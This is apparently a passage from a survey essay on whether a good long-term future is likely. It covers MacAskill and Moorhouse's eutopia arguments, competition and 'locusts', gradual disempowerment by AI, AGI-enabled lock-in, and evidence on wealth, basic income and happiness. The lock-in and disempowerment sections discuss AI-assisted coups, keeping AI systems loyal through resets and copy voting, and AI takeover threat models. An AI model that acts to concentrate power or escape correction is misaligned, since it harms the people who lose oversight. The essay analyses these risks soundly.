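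Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are unlikely to be right. Their survey does show that such views are harder to state precisely than one might expect. But every view they consider has odd implications, and someone who finds the 0.001% gamble harder to accept than the million galaxies of misery has a reason to stay easygoing. Many people would also be content with a future in which their friends and family live well and nothing terrible happens to anyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that anyone reading their essay probably doesn't think that way. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

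If someone is unsure which view is right, what they should aim for depends on how they compare the views. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, someone splits their confidence equally between three versions of utilitarianism, which score common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is about 0.53, but averaging assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views, and a person unsure between the views doesn't have to assume that. Some ways of comparing the views favor playing safe and aiming for common-sense utopia, while others favor risking extinction and even dystopia for a good chance of eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion about which comparison to use.

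### Surviving against flourishing

MacAskill uses these scores to compare two ways of improving the future. The expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*, where *S* is the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century and *F* is the expected score of the future if it does. With his rough figures of 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, the expected value is 0.08.

- Making survival certain would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value.
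- Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 72%.

The second gain is 36 times the first. On these figures, raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival. In general, the ratio is *S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*), which depends heavily on the values of *S* and *F*. The ratio is 361 if *S* is 95% and *F* is 5%, but only about 1.9 if *S* is 65% and *F* is 50%. If both were 80%, the two problems would be equally large. An easygoing person, who expects survivors to do well, might therefore put survival first.

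MacAskill and Trammell give another reason why preventing extinction might seem even less valuable. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that they live in the badly run world is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. The expected *F* of the future they saved is therefore only 1.9%, not the 10% they would have assumed by averaging the two worlds equally.

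A problem can be large without being a good one to work on. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his argument is that nobody knows how easy it is to make the far future better, so he claims only that flourishing belongs in the same range of priority as survival. A reply to readers of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, an online summary of the essay that seems to be his, also calls the work exploratory. The calculation also leaves out any special obligations people may have to those already alive, though MacAskill says these are a reason to care more about survival.

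### Whether people would come to aim at the good

A rare outcome can still be likely if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal make an aeroplane, but planes are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether anything would similarly guide society towards a near-best future.

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, below 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments in the essay, then settled on 5–10% after studying them. If no future were worse than extinction, an expected value of 10% would mean that the chance of a mostly-great future was at most 20%, and the chance of eutopia at most about 11%, because higher chances would push the expected value above 10%. Both chances could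 be higher if some futures were worse than extinction.

The most hopeful possibility is that nearly everyone discovers what is best and wants to bring it about. People already agree about a lot, including the value of health and wealth, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is mainly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people will have to decide what to use them for. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more. Two friends who set off from the same spot in any direction will still be close together after ten metres, but may not be after a hundred miles. If changes of mind were random steps, people who reflected for 100 times as long would on average end up ten times as far apart.

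Past moral progress is also less reassuring than it looks. People shaped by modern values will naturally think history has moved in the right direction. Some of the clearest improvements also happened because the victims of injustice protested and organised, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do. Engineers could design digital servants that never complain.

Superintelligent advisers might correct mistakes about facts and logic, which lie behind many moral disagreements. They might also find arguments no human would have thought of. But people might ask only how to get what they already want, just as politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. If you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that after a thousand years of reflection you would give the money to strangers instead, you would probably still buy the present.

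Moorhouse and MacAskill rely most on a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the truth may well be strange and demanding, so people might learn it and not act on it, or avoid learning it. If there are no such facts, it isn't clear why people with different starting points would reach the same moral views. Even two utilitarians who want to maximise pleasure would have to agree on which experiences, in which kinds of mind, are most pleasant.

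The dilemma is a good reason not to count on everyone agreeing, but its strength depends on the claim that few possible futures are mostly-great. If many different futures were mostly-great, people could reach one while keeping most of their disagreements.

Wealth might make people more generous. Someone who already has every comfort gains little from another billion dollars, but can always use it to help more people. Moorhouse and MacAskill test this idea by looking at billionaires' giving. Billionaires together own about $16 trillion. A 5% return would bring them $800 billion a year, and they give away roughly $50 billion, or about 6% of that. The comparison is a bit unfair, since they reinvest most of their income and gifts may make up 20–50% of what they spend. But some selfish wants also have no limit, such as wanting to live twice as long or to own more galaxies than a rival.

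Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest alone would bring about a near-best future. Self-interest can do good without anyone aiming at it. Bakers feed a town in order to earn a living, and people who sought wealth for their own families have made the whole world richer. But self-interest gives people little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and it may give them a reason to create digital servants that are useful to them but miserable.

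### What trade could add and threats could take away

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about a future in which only some people aim at the good and trade with everyone else. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob hates litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want to fill the universe with happy minds. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other 20 billion galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. AI could help by finding such bargains and making contracts that nobody can break.

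This works because the two groups want different things. If both wanted as many galaxies as possible but disagreed about how to use them, an equal split would give each about half of what it hoped for. Ten such groups would get a tenth each. They could do better if some use of the galaxies suited them all, such as creating beings who were both blissful and wise, but that compromise may be far from any group's ideal. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship would serve both gods.

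The timing of the bargain also matters. People who still need houses and medicine might give up distant galaxies for little in return, but once they are rich enough to have everything else, they may be less willing to trade because the galaxies are all they still want.

Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture many of them unless he hands over his share of resources. If he gives in, he has less left for what he values, and if he refuses, she may do it. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and the other 99% perfectly. If bad things matter as much as good ones, the future scores 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If they matter 100 times as much, it scores 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. MacAskill estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. At 10 times, the score would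 be 0.89. The danger is greater for people who give suffering much more weight than he does, or if threats use up a larger share of resources.

Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would accept a law against threats or that it would last. They haven't studied threats in depth, and little published work exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage them. They think that if people could prevent threats, trade would lead to a mostly-great future on most of the views they consider, except views like the total view, on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources.

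Trade also requires that some of the people with power have the correct values. If a handful of people hold all the power, it is less likely that any of them does, and nobody else has much to offer them. A majority could also vote to ban whatever a minority values most. MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that early decisions of this sort may be very hard to reverse.

In the 2026 discussion, a reader asked why anyone should aim for the island if they will probably miss it. The reader preferred to think of society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, whose crew should improve the ship and head for somewhere good within reach. Moorhouse agreed that people shouldn't just do whatever gives the highest chance of a great future, since that might mean handing all power to one person and hoping for the best. As a rule of thumb, he recommends asking whether an action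 makes great futures more likely, and he hopes this will usually favour the same actions as trying to make an ordinary future a little better. Both aims, for example, give reason to stop anyone from seizing power. The reader answered with a warning from the philosopher Gerald Gaus that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. One example would be a treaty that gave every existing person a comfortable life but closed the rest of space for good. Most people would probably sign it, even though on the total view it would give up almost all the value the future could have had.

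## Arguments over whether a good future would last

Even if people survive advanced AI and use it well, utopia is inevitable only if the good result lasts. A treaty that permanently closed space, for example, would need someone to enforce it permanently, and people have never kept a treaty for more than a tiny fraction of the time humanity could have left. Any good society faces the same problem. Some writers think competition would slowly erode it, while others think AI could make almost any society permanent, including a dreadful one.

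### How competition could wear a good society away

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined an economy of uploads, human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. An upload can do more work for less money if it replaces its own arithmetic with a module it buys, then its memory, and eventually its judgement. The uploads that replace most of themselves earn the most and make the most copies, until the economy is full of highly capable machines and nobody in it is conscious. In another version, the workers stay conscious but give up music, jokes and friendship because these no longer pay.

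Bostrom argued that evolution might not preserve activities such as singing, even though it gave humans a taste for them. He suggested that they spread partly as ways of showing off health and intelligence, and that minds able to prove their abilities with less effort would have no need to sing. He thought that under certain conditions the only remedy was a worldwide policy that changed which kinds of mind prosper. That would probably take a "singleton", his word for a single decision-maker at the top, such as a world government. Bostrom (2006) says in *What is a singleton?* that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral.

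Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* illustrates a similar process with fish farms. A thousand farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699, so the others are tempted to do the same. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination had so far kept such competition from destroying everything people value. He feared that technology would weaken all of these except perhaps coordination. He hoped for a superintelligence that shared human values and kept every rival in check, which would be a singleton.

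Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, thinks Alexander treats two different problems as one. In the first, everyone would be better off under an enforced agreement, as with the fish farmers or countries in an arms race. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will help people make such agreements. He worries more about the second, in which competitors have no wish to stop, because good values might then lose even if nobody wastes anything by the competitors' own standards.

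### Two groups and a hundred rounds of growth

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the pressure could be. Two groups start with equal resources. In every round, the Gardeners spend 10% of what they have on things they value for themselves, such as concerts, and reinvest the rest. The Expanders reinvest everything. Whatever the groups reinvest grows by the same factor, *g*. After *n* rounds, the Gardeners have (0.9*g*)ⁿ times what they started with and the Expanders have *g*ⁿ times, so *g* cancels out and the Gardeners' share of the total is:

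0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

After 10 rounds, 0.9ⁿ is about 0.35, which gives them 0.35/1.35, or 26%. The table shows how their share changes under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, no limits | 26% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
| Gardeners start with 99% | 97% | 34% | 0.3% |
| Equal start, but the land runs out after 10 rounds and is easy to defend | 26% | 26% | 26% |
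| Enforced agreement that both groups spend 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same agreement, but the Expanders get away with spending 9% | 47% | 37% | 25% |

A head start for the Gardeners only delays the point at which the Expanders overtake them. If the Gardeners begin with 99% of everything, that happens after 44 rounds. If they begin with a million times as much as the Expanders, it takes 132 rounds.

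If land can be defended, by contrast, neither group can grow at the other's expense once they have claimed all of it and live off what it yields. The Gardeners then keep the share they had when the last of it was claimed. An enforced agreement can preserve an equal split, but even a small amount of cheating accumulates over time.

If reinvested resources grow by half each round, the Gardeners are about 3.3 million times richer after 50 rounds than at the start, so they might live wonderfully even on 0.5% of the total. But they are in trouble if the Expanders can outbid them for something they need, or attack them.

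The result also depends on how much the concerts slow the Gardeners' growth. If resources grow by 5% a round and the Gardeners spend 10% of that growth, rather than 10% of everything they have, they still hold 38% of all resources after 100 rounds. If concerts make people work better, they might not slow growth at all. Nobody has tested how much an advanced society would lose by caring about things other than growth.

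### Rivals who want nothing but growth

The Gardeners could reinvest everything until the land ran out and hold their concerts afterwards. The idea that good people can always copy their rivals in this way is known as the "strategy-stealing assumption", and Carlsmith traces it to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He gives the example of a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way, and they differ only in what they finally do with them. (Gardeners who died before the land ran out would miss the concerts.)

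Carlsmith doubts that the assumption always holds. He imagines "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, locusts might burn it to get to the next one 1% faster. The paperclip machine would agree to a slower race to avoid wasting the galaxy, but locusts wouldn't, because they want the burning itself.

Good values might be a handicap in other ways too. People who refuse to lie or steal, or who stop to think before acting, may lose to people who don't. A society that protects frail biological humans has to defend something its enemies don't. Liberal democracies have done well over roughly the past century, but Carlsmith considers that a small sample of the possible political systems.

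When questioned, he admitted that his argument was slightly unfair, because he can search every possible set of values for one that beats goodness, whereas actual competition may never produce those values. But he also thinks competition favours anyone who starts to value power for its own sake, so it could push ordinary people and institutions towards being locusts even if nobody designs one.

He isn't sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts would probably have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and fight rivals. If any sufficiently intelligent mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness, though perhaps not much joy or kindness. But he thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, so nobody should gamble on it.

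How much the locusts could take depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack in space. No war has been fought there, but a reader of the talk guessed that the chance is about 80%, since distances are vast and a small part of a star system's resources might be enough to hold off an attacker. He inferred that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. An objection in the same discussion is that the most efficient structures in space may be large, slow targets. The reader also guessed that there is about a 40% chance that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a change in empty space itself that would destroy everything it reached. Defences that use few resources wouldn't help against that.

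Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would require people to prevent some kinds of competition, for example by banning the creation of locusts or limiting how fast anyone may expand. Anyone strong enough to stop every dangerous competitor could also block any reform. The idea of preventing competition this way frightens Carlsmith, and he compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

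### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition could also erode a good society through its own companies and governments. In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment: shell games and flinches*, Kulveit explains that the economy, the state and culture serve people largely because they depend on human thought and labour, and that this reason would disappear if machines replaced both.

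A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has reasons to build schools and listen to voters, because it needs healthy, educated workers and loses money if they strike. It would lose those reasons if machines did the work and staffed the police and the army, and a few AI companies paid nearly all the tax. A strike would then harm nobody. Ministers could still choose to treat people kindly, but nothing would force them to. Meanwhile, companies that kept human managers would lose business to companies that didn't. This could happen without any AI seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete with people in almost every role, including as decision-makers, artists and companions.

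*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, praises its point that, until now, a culture that made people unable to support themselves tended to die out. If machines produced everything, ideas that ruined people's lives could spread without that check.

Governments with large oil revenues offer a partial test of whether good institutions last when a state depends less on taxing its workers. Norway's has served its citizens well, although Norway was already a democracy when it found oil. Equatorial Guinea's has left much of the population poor. Good institutions can therefore survive for decades under these conditions, but they may need to be in place first. Both governments still rely on human soldiers and officials, so neither shows what would happen in a state that needed no people.

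Carlsmith accepts that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but he distinguishes doing the work from choosing the values it serves. Parents who hire a security guard don't protect their children themselves, but the guard still serves what they care about. Each person might similarly have an AI that earns money for them and defends their interests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks the danger is serious and knows of no good solution. But a reader commenting on his essay on the forum LessWrong suggests "corrigible" AI, which accepts correction and acts as an extension of its user, more like artificial legs than like servants carrying the user in a chair. Another reader points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* takes a different view, possibly because it doesn't predict that everyone will have such an AI.

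Even people who own productive machines might lose their position in society. Before the industrial revolution, English aristocrats owned most of the land and had the best political connections, but much of the new industrial wealth went to other people. The aristocrats stayed comfortable for a long time, so this is better evidence that an elite can lose its relative position than that its members become destitute.

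Rich people and companies bought influence long before AI, but ordinary people could still refuse to work or fight. Machines would take away that bargaining power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Voters losing their livelihoods might well interrupt it, so anyone who predicts disempowerment needs to explain why those voters wouldn't try, or why they would fail.

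Kulveit and colleagues think people could prevent disempowerment with international coordination, regulation and a lot more research. Their argument is therefore an objection to the idea that a good outcome requires no deliberate effort.

### How a society could become permanent

Competition, new inventions and the deaths of rulers have changed every society so far. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2023), in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could end this pattern. They think it would make it possible to build institutions that pursue chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They focus on whether this is feasible and say much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

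An institution of this kind would have to preserve its values. Writing does this badly, because nobody can ask the authors of the Bible what they think of a new technology. But a stored digital mind could be woken to answer questions, and copies of it would protect against damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing between repairs, and engineers repair the failures by following the majority. With three copies, the chance that at least two fail together is:

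3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies, the chance that at least three fail is about 0.00001 if the copies fail independently. A single meteor could destroy them all if they were in the same building, so the institution would keep them in different places.

The institution would also need to stay loyal to those values. AI systems could do all the essential work, so it wouldn't depend on soldiers or officials who might change sides. The systems' goals might still drift as they learned about the world, so the institution could reset them often, have unchanged copies check the ones that had learned more, and put important decisions to a vote of many copies. If a certain argument kept changing the systems' views, the institution could stop them from hearing it, or even halt progress in philosophy.

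Finally, it would have to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume for this step that it already has far more economic and military power than anyone else. It could then use few resources to watch potential rivals and stop them from arming or leaving for space. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

Death may have limited past regimes less than one might expect. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged, because most would soon lose power in some other way. The argument for permanence therefore can't rest on longer lives alone. It also depends on machines preventing coups and invasions.

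They consider the steps about storing values and fighting off threats solid, but are less certain that AI systems can be made loyal and kept loyal. Nobody has tested whether AI systems would stay loyal for even one century. For an institution to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its risk of collapse would have to average less than about one in 9.5 million a year, and no human institution has a record long enough to show a risk that low. Karnofsky also treats lock-in as a weak point in his own case for the importance of this century. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he calls his main account of it "pretty hand-wavy".

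Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer one general reason to expect lock-in anyway. If society had a fixed 0.1% chance each year of entering a permanent state, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 years and an over 99% chance within 5,000. People could avoid this by making permanent states impossible, but they would have to do so forever, which would itself be a kind of lock-in.

### From ten years in power to ten million

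MacAskill develops the idea in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), where he answers the objection that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but settles in one slot.

He adds several ways in which society might settle into a lasting state. With the right technology, Stalin could have copied his mind and filled the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies. A later dictator might not need the police if engineers designed citizens who loved him. Ordinary people might use the same technology on themselves. A believer, for example, might edit his brain so that no evidence could make him doubt his religion. Once society has invented everything it can, no new invention will threaten the power of the people in charge. And if star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them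 first could keep them indefinitely, much as the Gardeners kept their 26%.

Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. A world government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The idea depends on the risk falling at each stage. Suppose the rulers have a 90% chance of getting through each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the one before. After 10 stages, or 10,230 years, they have a 35% chance of still being in power. After 20 stages, or about 10 million years, the chance is 12%, and it keeps falling towards zero. But if they halve the risk each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance never drops below about 81%.

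MacAskill thinks people may already be able to start such a process. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. That figure is his judgement rather than a model's output. It rests partly on his view that a small lead in AI could quickly become a decisive one, though nobody has observed this happen. *Here Are The Pathways* notes that researchers have done little empirical work on whether someone could use AI to stage a coup.

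The same process could help people who want to avoid a hasty choice. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that short periods of reflection could lead to longer ones. For example, countries might agree to leave other star systems alone for ten years while they discuss how to share them, and use that time to negotiate a twenty-year agreement.

### The same protection for a utopia and a mistake

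MacAskill compares using an AI to enforce a constitution to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant. But Madison owned slaves, and the constitution he helped write protected slavery until 1865. If the framers could have enforced their views permanently, they might have preserved slavery along with freedom of speech.

The difficulty is general, because technology that could protect a good society would protect a bad one equally well. All the premises in the table are empirical, and nobody has tested them on anything like the scale these arguments require.

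| Premise | How it could help a good society last | How it could help a mistake last |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can keep the same goals for millennia | They go on protecting people's rights | They go on enforcing a rule that everyone now regrets |
| Rulers can live indefinitely | A wise founder can correct later errors | A cruel founder never dies |
| Engineers can choose the values of new minds | Each generation cares about the weak | Each generation inherits its makers' prejudices |
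| Defence in space is much easier than attack | Peaceful settlers are safe from locusts | Nobody can rescue the victims of a cruel settlement |

One compromise is to make only a few things permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest an institution that resists all changes except those made in ways it endorses, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection. It could stop a coup but still allow voters to abolish slavery.

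The founders would still have to decide who could vote, and they might get that wrong as well. If they gave digital minds the vote, for example, a company that made a billion of them could choose their opinions and win every election. The founders could forbid that, but they would have to foresee it and every other way of cheating that someone might invent over the next million years. If they let later generations revise the rules, those generations could fix the gaps, but they could also vote to remove the protections.

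## Evidence on what wealth and freedom from work do for people

Researchers have studied people living in conditions that resemble parts of a utopia, though never over a span like a million years. Countries have grown many times richer, some people have received unconditional money, others have lost their work, and thousands have moved into communities whose founders meant them to be perfect. None of these people lived in a world like the one Bostrom describes. Most of their neighbours still had jobs, people still judged each other partly by their work, and nobody could alter their own mind to remove boredom or envy.

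### Longer lives and more animals in sheds

Some of what older utopias promised has already happened. In the table, the historical figures for humans are rough estimates collected by Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford. The recent figures for life expectancy and child deaths come from the United Nations, and those for poverty come from the World Bank. The figures for chickens come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

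| Worldwide measure | Then | Recently |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | About 32 years in 1900 | 73 years in 2024 |
| Children who die before the age of five | About 43% in 1800 | 3.7% in 2023 |
| People in extreme poverty | About three quarters in 1820 | About 10% in 2025 |
| Chickens killed for food each year | 6.6 billion in 1961 | More than 75 billion in 2022 |

(The two poverty figures use different methods. The older one counts people who couldn't afford enough food, a little heating and a minimal place to live. The newer one counts people who live on less than $3 a day at 2021 prices.)

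The first three rows are good evidence that science and wealth can make life longer and less desperate under very different governments and religions. They support the part of Amodei's forecast that he is most confident about. But the improvement wasn't automatic. In several countries in southern Africa, life expectancy fell by more than ten years between 1990 and the early 2000s as HIV spread. Effective drugs existed from 1996, but for years most people who needed them couldn't get them.

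The suffering of farmed chickens makes it hard to treat these trends as proof that the world as a whole has improved. People buy more meat as they get richer, and cheap feed and antibiotics let farmers keep enormous numbers of birds indoors. There is no agreed way to compare a chicken's misery with a child's survival, so the table can't show whether overall welfare has risen or fallen. It does show people using new wealth in a way that many of them, when asked, find hard to defend. Abundance might make animal-free meat cheap enough to end this kind of farming, though people would still have to choose it.

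### Whether richer people and richer countries are happier

Money clearly helps people who are hungry or ill, but its effect on everyone else is less clear. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?*, the economist Richard Easterlin (1974) found that rich Americans were happier than poor ones, but that Americans as a whole were no happier around 1970 than in the late 1940s, although the country had become much richer. He argued that people compare themselves with those around them, so a pay rise makes you feel better off if your neighbours don't get one, but not if everyone does.

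The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008) with data from far more countries. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, and doubling income made roughly as much difference between countries as between people in the same country. This is evidence that satisfaction doesn't depend only on how people rank among their neighbours. Satisfaction also tended to rise as countries grew richer, although those data are noisier and the United States remained an exception.

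Easterlin answered that his critics had confused the ups and downs of the business cycle with growth over decades. He and his colleagues pointed to China, where consumption per person rose at least fourfold between 1990 and 2010 without any clear rise in life satisfaction. But Chinese state firms also laid off tens of millions of workers in those years, many of whom had expected to keep their jobs for life. China may be evidence that growth doesn't make people happier, or that losing security offsets the benefit of a lot of growth.

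In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people's moment-to-moment happiness rises with income and then flattens somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021) contradicted this finding, using over a million reports from people prompted by their phones at random moments to say how they felt. Happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it, so each doubling of income went with the same increase in happiness.

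Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) they report that the flattening is real but confined to the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in that group stops rising at about $100,000. For people in the middle it keeps rising steadily, and for the happiest it rises faster above $100,000 than below. (Deaton took no part, and Killingsworth and colleagues warn readers not to assume that he endorses their conclusions.)

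They suggest that the unhappy minority may suffer from things that more money can't relieve once a person has enough, such as heartbreak, bereavement or clinical depression. Better medicine might cure the depression and prevent some of the bereavements, but it probably couldn't relieve heartbreak without editing people's minds.

The differences are also small. On a 100-point scale, people with household incomes of $250,000 were only about five points happier than people with $15,000. That gap is about four doublings of income, so each doubling adds a little over one point. The thousandfold growth that Drexler imagines would be ten doublings, or about 12 points if the trend continued that far, which nobody knows. Killingsworth's subjects were working-age Americans with jobs, so his data also don't show how people feel when their income no longer depends on working.

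*Income and Well-Being* finds that higher absolute income and higher income relative to other people both reduce negative emotion, but only higher relative income increases positive emotion. If that is right, wealth shared equally would make people less anxious and sad without making them more cheerful. That could still be far better than any society so far, especially for people who now worry about paying the rent.

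### Money without the need to earn it

Most of these studies only show that income and happiness go together. Cheerful people may find it easier to earn money, and an illness can leave someone both unemployed and unhappy. To test what money itself does, researchers can give it to people chosen at random and see what changes.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes a large trial of this kind by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped to fund. OpenResearch assigned 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month as a comparison group. The participants lived in Texas and Illinois and were aged 21 to 40 at the start. Their households had made an average of about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payments raised household income by about 40%.

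The people who received $1,000 a month worked one to two hours a week (about 5%) less than the comparison group, and their partners cut their hours by about as much. The recipients' labour market participation rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. The first version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* put this difference at 2.0 points, a figure that newspapers quoted widely, but later revisions raised it. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

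Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues can rule out even small increases in the time they spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. This gives little support to the idea that people in a workless society would take up study and sport, though an extra hour or two a week is too little time to learn a demanding skill. In *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found that other members of the household were significantly more likely to enrol in education or training. They also found suggestive evidence that some recipients got on better with their partners.

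The effect on wellbeing faded after the first year, when recipients did better than the comparison group on every component, including life satisfaction and the balance of good and bad feelings. In the second year the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. By the end, recipients reported slightly lower wellbeing than the comparison group, though this difference could also have been due to chance. Vivalt and colleagues link this decline to the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to get used to what they have.

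That may well be right, but two features of the trial could have produced the same pattern. Vivalt and colleagues note that payments began in November 2020, so the first year fell during the pandemic, when extra money may have been unusually comforting. Recipients also knew when the payments would stop, and by the third year they were looking harder for work. In *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues describe plans to study what happened to recipients after the payments ended.

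Working hours don't always fall when people receive money like this. The City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026) followed 150 randomly chosen applicants in California who received $1,000 a month for two years. On average, they worked about as many hours a week as the comparison group, but fewer of them reported working full time and more reported working part time.

None of these people could stop working for good, because a thousand dollars a month doesn't support a family in Dallas or Chicago and the payments lasted only three years. Recipients also still shared their neighbours' attitudes. When comparing survey answers with official records, Vivalt and colleagues mention that recipients seem to have valued work more than the comparison group did and to have thought worse of people who don't work. In a society where nobody had a job, people might have nobody to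 disapprove of in this way, or they might disapprove of others for something else.

Lottery prizes come closer to lasting wealth. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed about 3,300 Swedish lottery players in 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players who had the same chances but won different amounts, or nothing, so luck alone determined how much each player won. The table shows the effect of each $100,000 won, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

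| Measure | Effect of $100,000 | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | Yes |
| Overall life satisfaction | 0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.016 | No |
| Mental health | 0.013 | No |

The gain in life satisfaction lasted, contrary to the popular belief that winners soon squander the money or get used to it, but it was only about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Most of it came from winners feeling better about their finances. They may also have been more satisfied with their spare time, although that result just missed statistical significance.

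The Swedish and American results are probably consistent. If each dollar had the same effect as in the Swedish study, the $36,000 that each American recipient got would raise life satisfaction by about 0.013 standard deviations, far too little for a trial with 3,000 people to detect.

The Swedish effect can't continue at the same rate forever, either. For a typical winner, $100,000 added about 7% to the household's income over the rest of their life. Doubling that income would take about ten such increases and raise satisfaction by about 0.7 points. Ten doublings would then raise average satisfaction from 7.2 to about 14 on a scale that stops at 10. Either the benefit of extra wealth shrinks at some point, or people start using the scale differently, and no lottery has prizes big enough to show which.

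Lottery winners mostly kept their jobs. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues) used official records to follow about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age. A prize of about $140,000 reduced yearly earnings by 5.5% of the average, mainly because winners worked shorter hours, and the reduction lasted more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than others to change their employer or occupation. Perhaps they liked their work, or perhaps the prizes were too small to retire on. Either way, their work was still useful to someone and earned them a wage, which would not be true if machines could do it better at almost no cost.

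### What people lose when they lose work

Around 1930 the textile factory in Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed, and about three quarters of the families had nobody left in work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described the result in *Marienthal* (1933). The villagers had more free time than ever and did less with it. Loans from the library fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging. Men on the main street walked slowly and kept stopping. When asked how they had spent their day, many could hardly remember what they had done between getting up and lunch. The women were less idle because they still had homes to run.

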